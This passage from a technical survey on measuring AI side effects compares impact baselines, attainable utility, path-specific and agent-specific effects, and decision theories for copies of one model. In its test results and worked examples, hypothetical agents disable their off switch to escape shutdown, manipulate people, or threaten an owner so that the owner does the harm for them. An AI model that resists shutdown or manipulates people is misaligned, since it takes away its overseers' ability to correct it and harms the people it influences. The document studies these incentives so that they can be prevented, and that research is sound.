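The penalty uses an absolute value, so it counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will be shut down and unable to achieve any goals, so escaping shutdown is a large gain. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise the escape.

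### Which baselines passed

When combined with relative reachability that discounts slow routes, the starting-state baseline failed the sushi test and the baseline of never acting failed the vase test. The baseline of doing nothing at this step passed both, as well as the box test. Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests in small grid worlds. In the first two, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a pedestrian. Every agent with a penalty passed both, and the agent without one failed both. Results on the other three tests depended on the baseline. In these, the agent had to leave its off switch working, rescue a vase without putting it back, and let a pallet travel to the person waiting for it.

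| Agent | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, doing nothing at this step | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, counting only losses | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, without simulating later steps | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, never acting | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, never acting, counting only losses | Fail | Fail | Pass |
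| No penalty | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failure in the third row can make the penalty far too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point a step, with future points discounted by a factor of 0.996 a step. Staying on forever is worth 250 points. The agent has two steps in which it can disable its off switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so doing nothing is worth 249 points. Disabling the switch immediately therefore has a penalty of only 1. The penalty should be 250, because the real alternative is shutdown.

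Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the off switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues found that theirs disabled it. The difference is probably due to the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues set this weight, λ, to 0.67 and report that the agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and for each penalty kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing the designers' true preferences. That score would not be available outside a test.

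### What later work has kept

Both methods were tested in small grid worlds, and most of the baselines came from perfect simulators. Exact relative reachability also requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is infeasible for a system as large as a bank or an economy.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the weight λ while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers no longer have to guess λ, but they must still choose the baseline action and decide which outcomes are undesirable.

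*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and protects people's options only if they happen to coincide with the agent's. An agent would incur no penalty for emptying a stranger's savings account if doing so didn't affect any of its auxiliary goals. The paper instead prioritizes a constraint based on the recipient of the agent's care.

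According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents through evaluations. ToolEmu, one such evaluation, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions can be found without doing damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much extra fuel an agent will use to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. These evaluations don't need a general formula for the baseline, because their designers have already decided what counts as harm.

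Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, again use the world without the agent as the baseline, but compare its value instead of its state. The baseline value is the expected value, by the designers' true preferences, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is detrimental. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. It is usually far lower than the baseline value because people have long shaped the world to suit their preferences.

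If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 99 has done slight damage, and one that achieves 5 has lost 95 per cent of the difference between the two. Rescuing a vase raises the value above the baseline, so this comparison gives the agent no reason to break it afterwards. But the comparison requires the designers' true preferences, which Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues were trying to do without. Marklund and colleagues intend their definition for theoretical analysis, where one can assume such preferences exist without writing them down.

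### When doing nothing does harm

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that their best baseline fails for a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, it stops steering and the car crashes. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that is dangerous to interrupt, which would include surgery.

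The attainable utility formula gives a worse result. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the car gets round the bend and 1 if it crashes. Steering has a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18, which is divided by a scale of 2 and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 6 points by steering. It loses nothing by letting the car crash, so it prefers the crash unless the reward for getting round the bend exceeds about 6.

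The same feature of the formula gave the right result in the off-switch test. A shutdown and a crash both take away the agent's options if it does nothing, and the formula counts avoiding either one as impact. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize steering away from the crash, but it also does not penalize disabling the off switch. To treat the two cases differently, the agent needs to know that people want the shutdown but not the crash.

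One solution is a better default action, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task. "Do nothing" is a general instruction, but it is ambiguous for a car. It could mean that the wheel stays at its last angle, or that the motor loses power and the wheel straightens. On a bend, the car would end up in a different place in each case.

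Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a case in which the harm is already under way. They based it on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent earns one point for reaching a goal and loses a hundredth of a point per step. It earns nothing for rescuing people or sparing vats. In one layout, a person is trapped in a vat that stands in the agent's way:

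| What the agent's training counts | Vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| The task and side effects | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| The task and empathy | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The agent trained only on the task rescued people by accident, because it smashed the vat to take a short cut. When the vat stood to one side, it rescued nobody. The side-effect penalty made the agent leave the vat alone, so it didn't rescue the trapped person.

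The empathy term works because the agent can fall into a vat during training and learn how little it can achieve from there. It then values other people's situations as if they were its own. With all three terms, the agent rescued almost everyone in every layout with a trapped person, and it sometimes took a detour to avoid smashing an empty vat. The experiment does not show that this balance would hold elsewhere, because the researchers built a world where being trapped is as bad for the agent as for the person.

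### Silence, human practice and rival systems

For a system that only answers questions, doing nothing means staying silent, which is the baseline Bengio and colleagues use. This baseline is misleading when someone is relying on an answer. If a medical helpline's AI doesn't reply to a caller who describes a heart attack, its impact compared with silence is zero by definition, even if the caller dies. Silence can also convey information, as it did to the depositors who expected a forecast.

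The AI can be compared with existing human practice, meaning the policy people now follow or would follow if nobody introduced the AI. This baseline suits a system that takes over work people already do, because that work would continue without the AI. Its weakness is that the existing practice may be bad. If loan officers wrongly refuse 30 per cent of sound applicants from one district, an AI that does the same has no impact by this measure, and one that wrongly refuses 20 per cent counts as an improvement.

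Human practice also changes. If the bank inspectors retire and nobody replaces them, the failure rate without the AI might rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The forecaster's warning, which made no difference before, would now seem to prevent 20 failures in every 100 weak banks, although the forecaster had not improved. Anyone who uses this baseline therefore has to specify a date. In the no-agent world of Marklund and colleagues, that date is the moment the agent becomes available, and human activity continues from there.

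Comparing an AI with another AI suits a buyer who has already decided to use one of the two. Medical researchers similarly can test a drug against a placebo or a rival drug. But this comparison can also excuse a harmful system. Suppose two companies have built the same harmful model, and each will release it if the other does not. Each company's release makes no difference compared with its rival's, even though whichever company releases the model causes all of the harm compared with neither releasing it. A developer who can choose the rival has an even easier excuse, because nearly any forecaster looks helpful compared with one under which 70 per cent of weak banks fail.

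### Three ways to settle the default

For Richens and colleagues, a question about harm is incomplete until it specifies a causal model, a utility function, a default action or policy and, where necessary, the causal paths that count. They argue that no single default suits every case, and that people usually imply a default when they ask about harm.

Their example of two treatments for a disease illustrates this. Suppose the same patient dies without treatment in three cases. In the first, a passing stranger failed to treat the patient, so the implied default is no treatment and the harm is zero. In the second, a doctor withheld treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, so the default is treatment 1. That treatment would have cured 60 per cent of the patients who die untreated, so the expected harm is 0.6 of a life. In the third, the guidelines prescribed treatment 2, which all patients survive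 except the fifth who have an allergy, so the expected harm is 0.8.

Even a "no treatment" baseline may need to specify what other care people receive. Richens and colleagues imagine a trial in which the untreated group receives additional care. The treatment's benefit is smaller if the comparison includes that care. Similarly, when people without an AI receive extra help, an evaluator comparing the AI with "no AI" has to decide whether to include that help in the comparison.

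Bengio and colleagues specify the alternative in the system's design. For the predictor, it is silence, and for a guardrail over another AI, it is a safe action, such as a driverless car slowing down and pulling over. This is more cautious than letting whoever asks the question choose the alternative, because the system will actually carry out the safe action whenever the guardrail rejects something. Someone must still establish that this action is safe in each situation, since pulling over would be dangerous on a bridge that is about to collapse.

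Chen has a contract set the default before the operator can see the tolls. Suppose that making a payment carries a risk of $500, drafting it for approval carries a risk of $100, and promising to pay the supplier next week carries a risk of $450. An operator who could choose the default after seeing these figures would choose the promise instead of the draft, reducing the toll on the payment from $400 ($500 − $100) to $50 ($500 − $450).

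The default is the action that serves the same purpose while committing the operator to as little as possible in the outside world. For a stock trade, it is a simulated trade, and for deleting a database table, it is a note proposing the deletion. Chen does not claim that the resulting toll is the only correct one. The toll has a definite value only once the contract fixes the default, the agent's later behaviour, the measure of risk, the boundary of the account and the set of admissible causal models.

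This arrangement does not penalize harm from inaction. Chen charges a toll only for actions whose effects differ from those of a null action, so doing nothing incurs no toll. Actions that reduce risk earn no credit either. An agent that lets a hospital's electricity bill go unpaid therefore owes no toll, and paying the bill would at best also result in a toll of zero. The contract could name prompt payment as the default for such bills, but that would abandon the rule that the default should commit the operator to as little as possible.

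### Whether a baseline can be neutral

A baseline can be described without making a value judgement. The starting state is a physical fact, and so is what happens after a motor loses power. Someone makes a value judgement when they use the baseline to decide what the AI should be penalised or blamed for.

Turner and colleagues explain what each of the three step-by-step baselines assumes. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged for achieving the correct goal. The never-acting baseline assumes that processes under way at the start would arrange it that way. The baseline of doing nothing at this step assumes that those processes, including people's responses, keep doing so as the agent acts. Even if we knew whether people would tidy up after a robot, judging whether the result is a good arrangement would depend on what we want.

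Richens and colleagues consider avoiding the choice of default by calculating the harm relative to every available one and taking the largest value, but they find this undesirable in all their examples. The stranger who walked past the dying patient would count as causing a harm of 0.8 of a life by failing to provide the best drug available. Using this rule is still a moral choice, and a demanding one, because it counts every failure to do the best possible thing as a harm. It also requires a list of the available actions, so someone has to decide whether the stranger could have obtained the drug.

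Another way to avoid choosing a baseline is to have the AI take the action with the best expected outcome, since subtracting the same baseline from every action's outcome does not change which is best. But this requires a full statement of how good each outcome is, and designers use side-effect penalties because they do not trust themselves to write one. It also removes the distinction between causing harm and failing to help, which many people want an AI to respect.

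An evaluator can report the difference from several baselines, as in the table of bank failures, and let the reader choose between them. For a guardrail with a threshold, someone has to choose the baseline before the system runs, because that choice can change what the guardrail does. If it withholds any warning that raises the risk of failure by at least 0.03, it releases the warning in that table when the alternative is silence but withholds it when the alternative is the rival forecaster. The person who chooses may not represent everyone affected. In Chen's scheme, the parties to a contract choose the baseline, and a supplier whose invoice stays in the drafts folder may not be one of them.

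## Effects through other people, other systems and copies

Most of the bank forecaster's effects depend on what depositors, owners and supervisors do after they read its warnings. If a warning's effects are defined by intervening on the warning, the results of all these people's choices count as its effects. This is causally correct, but it creates problems when designers penalise an AI for its effects.

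### Responsibility for other people's choices

Before the work on attainable utility preservation, Turner described an AI as clingy if it stops people from having certain effects as well as avoiding those effects itself. Suppose designers penalise a household robot for every broken vase that would have stayed whole if the robot had done nothing. The robot moves a vase from a cupboard to a table, and the owner, who hates it, smashes it. The vase would have survived in the cupboard, so the robot is penalised. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to hide the vase or keep its owner out of the room. The never-acting baseline gave the AI no such reason to interfere in the sushi example, where the customer was going to eat the sushi anyway, but it does here because the owner is responding to what the robot did.

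Turner asks when an agent could truthfully say that it did not start a forest fire. It might light the fire, persuade someone to light it, provoke someone without meaning to, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone striking a match. None of these fires would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so comparing with inaction does not distinguish the cases. Turner suspects that people distinguish them because they cannot foresee all the results of their actions. An AI that accurately predicted everyone's reactions would have to count all these fires as ones it started.

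Designers could instead exempt whatever people choose to do. One method simulates the robot doing nothing while people behave as if they had seen it act, so their reactions occur in both worlds and cancel. This fails for the vase, because the owner can't smash a vase that is still in the cupboard. Turner therefore compares each step of the robot's plan with the same plan cut short one step earlier, and argues that this penalizes the robot for its own effects but not for the owner's.

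The exemption creates a loophole, because an AI that would be penalized for breaking the vase can use threats or persuasion to get the owner to break it. Turner concludes that designers face a trade-off. Holding an AI responsible for everything that results from its actions gives it a reason to restrict people's freedom, but exempting people's choices requires assuming that the AI cannot corrupt those people.

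One objection is that restraining people is itself a large change, so a broad enough penalty would discourage it. Turner replies that he does not know how to measure that change without giving the AI a strong incentive to offset its own effects. He also doubts that a formula could distinguish someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who breaks it for their own reasons, unless the formula included a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

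### Counting some routes and not others

Path-specific effects make that judgement explicit. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a definition that Judea Pearl published in 2001. Let a be the action, ā a default action and G′ the arrows in the causal graph that should carry the effect. The arrows in G′ transmit the values that result from a, while all other arrows transmit the values their source variables would have had under ā. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

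Suppose that a warning about a weak bank makes depositors withdraw money and makes owners raise capital, and that neither group reacts to the other. The figures below are invented to agree with the running example, in which a warning lowers a weak bank's risk of failure from 60 to 50 per cent:

| Probability of failure | Owners do nothing | Owners raise capital |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors stay | 0.60 | 0.20 |
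| Depositors withdraw | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The total effect of the warning is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The effect through depositors alone is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, and the effect through owners alone is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. These add up to −0.20 instead of −0.10, because new capital reduces the risk by 40 percentage points if depositors stay but only 30 if they withdraw. A guardrail that counted only the effect through depositors would block a warning that makes the bank safer overall.

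Measuring these effects is harder if the routes share an early step. For example, depositors and owners might both learn of the warning from a newspaper. Isolating the depositors' route would then mean combining depositors who read the alarming coverage with owners who read what the paper would have printed without a warning. This requires both versions of the coverage for the same case, but only one is ever printed. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot determine such effects when they extend beyond one time step. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions, as they do for other case-level counterfactuals.

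The purpose of the paper is to train agents that have no incentive to manipulate people. It calls part of the environment *delicate* if designers find it hard to say what it should be like and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let Z be the delicate variables. The agent's score for action a is

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the return from a if Z had turned out as it would have under the default. Changing Z cannot improve this score.

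In the smallest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because each new decision starts from the person's current position.

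Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Training repeatedly replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. Path-specific scoring slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences. Removing the incentive to manipulate people is therefore enough only when influence without that incentive does little harm, and the paper calls proving this in advance an open challenge.

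### Influence as a means and as a side effect

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, has separate definitions for these two kinds of influence. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable helps it to achieve its goal. It has an *impact incentive* if pursuing the goal changes the variable at all, whether or not the change is useful. Let W be the variable, π′ a baseline policy, δ a measure of distance and c a threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

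E[δ(W^π, W^π′)] > c

where W^π is the value of W under π. The printed definition restricts W to variables that the decision cannot affect. This must be a slip, because the distance would then always be zero.

Suppose every policy that maximizes the forecaster's accuracy adds $40 million to withdrawals in all circumstances, compared with silence. If δ is the absolute difference, the forecaster has an impact incentive on withdrawals for any threshold below $40 million, even if withdrawals do not improve its accuracy.

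The causal graph shows which incentives are possible. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through W to the goal, whereas an impact incentive requires only that the decision can affect both W and the goal, perhaps by separate paths. For example, a recommender may change users' opinions without gaining anything from the change, if the most persuasive videos are also the ones users already prefer.

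Carey points out that penalising the distance between W and its baseline value creates a control incentive, because keeping W near the baseline becomes part of the agent's goal. The result is similar to clinginess. For example, a recommender that is penalised for any change in its users' opinions has a reason to suppress material from other people that might change them. Carey considers such a penalty appropriate when designers know how the variable should behave, for instance if they want the system to resist content creators who push users towards extremism. If designers object only to manipulation by the system itself, Carey recommends a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests.

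The diagnosis also depends on how someone models the system. Carey describes an AI that learns to predict the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the modeller treats the real reward as the AI's goal, the AI may have a control incentive on the future state of the world, whereas its influence on that state is only a side effect if the modeller treats the predicted reward as the goal. Both models describe the same physical system, so the choice between them doesn't change any harm it does.

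### Effects through one particular person or system

Investigators sometimes want to know how much of an AI's effect passed through one person's decisions. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can overrule it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died, but the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This does not show that E was the better treatment, because the clinician might have distrusted E and substituted a third treatment, F, which worked.

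To separate these possibilities, the definition uses three worlds:

1. In the alternative world, the AI recommends E. The investigator records what the clinician would do from then on.
2. In the actual world, the AI recommends C. The investigator records the AI's later recommendations.
3. In the combined world, the AI recommends C and then repeats its actual later recommendations, while the clinician does what they would have done in the alternative world.

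The clinician-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in the combined world minus its probability in the actual world, which is 0 or 1 because the outcome is already known. If the clinician would have substituted F, the patient receives F in the combined world and lives, so the whole effect passes through the clinician. If the clinician would have accepted E, they accept C in the combined world and the patient dies, so the clinician-specific effect is zero.

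Path-specific effects compare only two worlds, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that they can give strange results here. With one choice of arrows, the effect through the clinician is always zero if the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and responds only to the patient's condition, even though an earlier treatment may have changed that condition. With another, the effect can be positive even if the clinician never overrules the AI.

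Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated an AI and a clinician choosing among eight treatments to try to keep a patient alive for 20 rounds. They trained the AI to overrate antibiotics and underrate drugs that raise blood pressure, which gave the clinician grounds to overrule it. They took 100 failed cases for each level of trust in the AI, and kept 9,197 alternative actions that would have had at least an 80 per cent chance of preventing the death. At a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that most of the benefit would have come from a different response by the clinician. The average effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

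The 40 per cent applies only to failed cases in which one different action would probably have saved the patient. The calculation also needs an assumption about noise, because no one observes all three worlds. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that more noise never lowers the result. The sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen rankings, but in a separate test with a known causal model, the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate.

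Designers may also want an agent to influence other agents. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train teams of game-playing agents by rewarding each one for changing its teammates' futures. They use a learned model to replace one agent's action with alternatives, simulate how all the agents respond over several steps and measure how far the teammates' futures diverge. An agent can also influence its teammates by getting in their way, so the method reduces this reward when the team's prospects worsen. Yu and colleagues report that final performance improved by an average of 26.9 per cent on one group of games and 10.1 per cent on another.

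### When either of two systems would be enough

Two separate forecasters each have an impact of zero if either one's warning would be enough to start a run, as with the two simultaneous warnings that a guardrail checks one at a time. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.1 with no warning and 0.9 with one or both. Withholding one warning then leaves the probability at 0.9, while withholding both lowers it by 0.8. Neither warning comes first, unlike in cases of preemption, so there is no reason to call one of them the real cause.

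If a run needs both warnings, the opposite problem arises. Withholding either one prevents the run, so each forecaster has an impact of 0.8. These impacts add up to 1.6, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

One solution is to intervene on the group as a whole. The pair has an impact of 0.8 in both cases, which is the right figure for a regulator who can stop both forecasters. The group must be the smallest that has this impact, because otherwise one could add a weather service to it and count that service as a cause of the run.

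Another solution is to divide the group's impact among its members. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, credits each forecaster with the average change it makes by joining, taken over every order in which the forecasters could join. When either warning is enough, the first forecaster to join makes a difference of 0.8 and the second makes none, so each receives 0.4. When a run needs both warnings, the second to join makes the whole difference, and each again receives 0.4.

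| | Impact of stopping one | Impact of stopping both | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either warning is enough | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A run needs both warnings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Equal shares may be a fair way to divide damages, but they don't show whether stopping only one forecaster would prevent the run, which a regulator who can stop only one needs to know. They also depend on how one counts the parties. If the rival forecaster splits into two services, each able to start a run alone, the first forecaster's share falls from 0.4 to 0.27, although its warning is unchanged.

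*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) builds on agent-specific effects. It splits the total effect of an action into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through the state of the environment, then divides the agents' part among the individual agents using a set of axioms.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask a similar question about the stages of training a single model. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's performance and its performance if training had skipped that stage's updates. If two stages would each have been enough to teach a model the same harmful stereotype, skipping either one leaves the stereotype in place, so both have zero effect under this definition. To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues estimate each training step's effect and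 add the estimates. The sum ignores interactions between steps, so it may be inaccurate when one step could substitute for another.

### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose that 1,000 investors each consult a copy of the same AI model about the same share. The copies receive the same input and all recommend selling, and each sale lowers the price by 0.02 per cent. Changing one copy's output to "hold" makes the fall in price 0.02 percentage points smaller. Changing the rule that all the copies follow prevents all 1,000 sales, which avoids a fall of about 20 per cent if the effects add. If each sale instead takes 0.02 per cent off the price left by the one before, the total fall avoided is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 18.1 per cent.

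A guardrail that checks outputs one at a time would miss this fall, as it would miss other small effects that add up. To catch them, it would have to evaluate the shared policy, as Bengio and colleagues do in their second definition.

Copies that share a policy can still act differently. If only 600 of the copies receive the input that leads to a sale, changing the rule for that input makes a difference of 12 per cent. If the copies choose at random, the policy sets the probability of selling, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 removes 500 sales on average, or 10 per cent.

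### Three decision theories

Now suppose that one of the copies is deciding what to recommend. Selling is worth 1 per cent of the holding to each client, perhaps because of a tax saving, but any fall in price hurts every client equally. Decision theories specify which consequences a decision-maker should count when comparing its options. Let A₁ be this copy's output, x the input that all the copies receive, f the function they all compute and Y the fall in price. The theories compare:

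- causal decision theory: E[Y | do(A₁ = sell)] with E[Y | do(A₁ = hold)]
- evidential decision theory: E[Y | A₁ = sell] with E[Y | A₁ = hold]
- functional decision theory: E[Y | do(f(x) = sell)] with E[Y | do(f(x) = hold)]

Causal decision theory counts only what the copy's own output causes. The other 999 copies can't observe that output before they act, so they act the same way whether this copy recommends selling or holding. The copy therefore subtracts a loss of only 0.02 per cent from the 1 per cent gain, finds selling 0.98 per cent better than holding, and recommends it. If every copy reasons this way, every client loses 20 per cent to gain 1 per cent.

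In evidential decision theory, one copy's output is evidence about what the other copies do. If this copy sells, the others almost certainly sell too, so the difference is 20 per cent and the copy should recommend holding.

Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an agent compares what would follow from each possible output of the function behind its decision. All the copies compute that function on the same input, so changing its output changes every copy's output. The difference is again 20 per cent, and the recommendation is to hold.

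The disagreement depends on the copies acting independently of one another's outputs. If each copy instead sells as soon as it sees the price drop, one sale sets off all the rest by lowering the price, so causal decision theory also counts the full 20 per cent.

### Shared code and shared evidence

Evidential and functional decision theory give different answers when outputs match for a reason other than the models being copies. Suppose 1,000 companies each built a model unrelated to the others, and all the models read the same report on a firm's accounts. They all sell if the report is bad and all hold if it is good, so their sales look like those of 1,000 copies.

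| Fall in price due to one sale, in per cent | Copies of one model | Unrelated models, same report |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Evidential, contents of the report unknown | 20 | 20 |
| Evidential, contents of the report known | 20 | 0.02 |
| Functional | 20 | 0.02 |

To someone who has not seen the report, one model's decision to sell is evidence that the report is bad and that the other models will sell too. But the decision did not make the report bad, and changing the decision would not stop the other 999 models from selling. The shared report confounds the conditional comparison, just as loan losses do for the bank forecaster.

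Knowing what the report says removes this correlation, provided that one model's decision reveals nothing else about how the others reason. If the model's response to the report is fixed, however, the conditional comparison is undefined because any other response has zero probability, which violates positivity. Among copies of one model, knowing the input does not remove the correlation. After a copy reads the report, f(x) remains uncertain from its position until it finishes deciding, and its decision then reveals what all the other copies will do.

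In a causal graph, the shared code and the report would both have arrows to all 1,000 outputs. But changing the AI's code would change every copy's output, while changing one of the unrelated models would change only that model's output. Someone would have to alter the report to change all the unrelated models' outputs.

A developer can estimate the impact of a shared model without choosing between the decision theories. The developer fixes the code before any copy runs, and the code causes all the outputs. Under both causal and functional decision theory, the whole 20 per cent is therefore a result of the developer's choice. The same is true under evidential decision theory, unless that choice is itself evidence about the market. The theories differ only when a copy that is already running considers the impact of its own output.

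Functional decision theory also requires supposing that the function f gave a different output for x. This is mathematically impossible, because f gives one definite output for x, and there is no agreed method for working out what would follow. The answer seems clear enough for exact copies, but much less clear for models that developers have fine-tuned separately from the same original. If changing one model's reasoning meant that 800 of the 1,000 outputs changed, the difference would be 16 per cent, but the theory provides no method for calculating the figure of 800.
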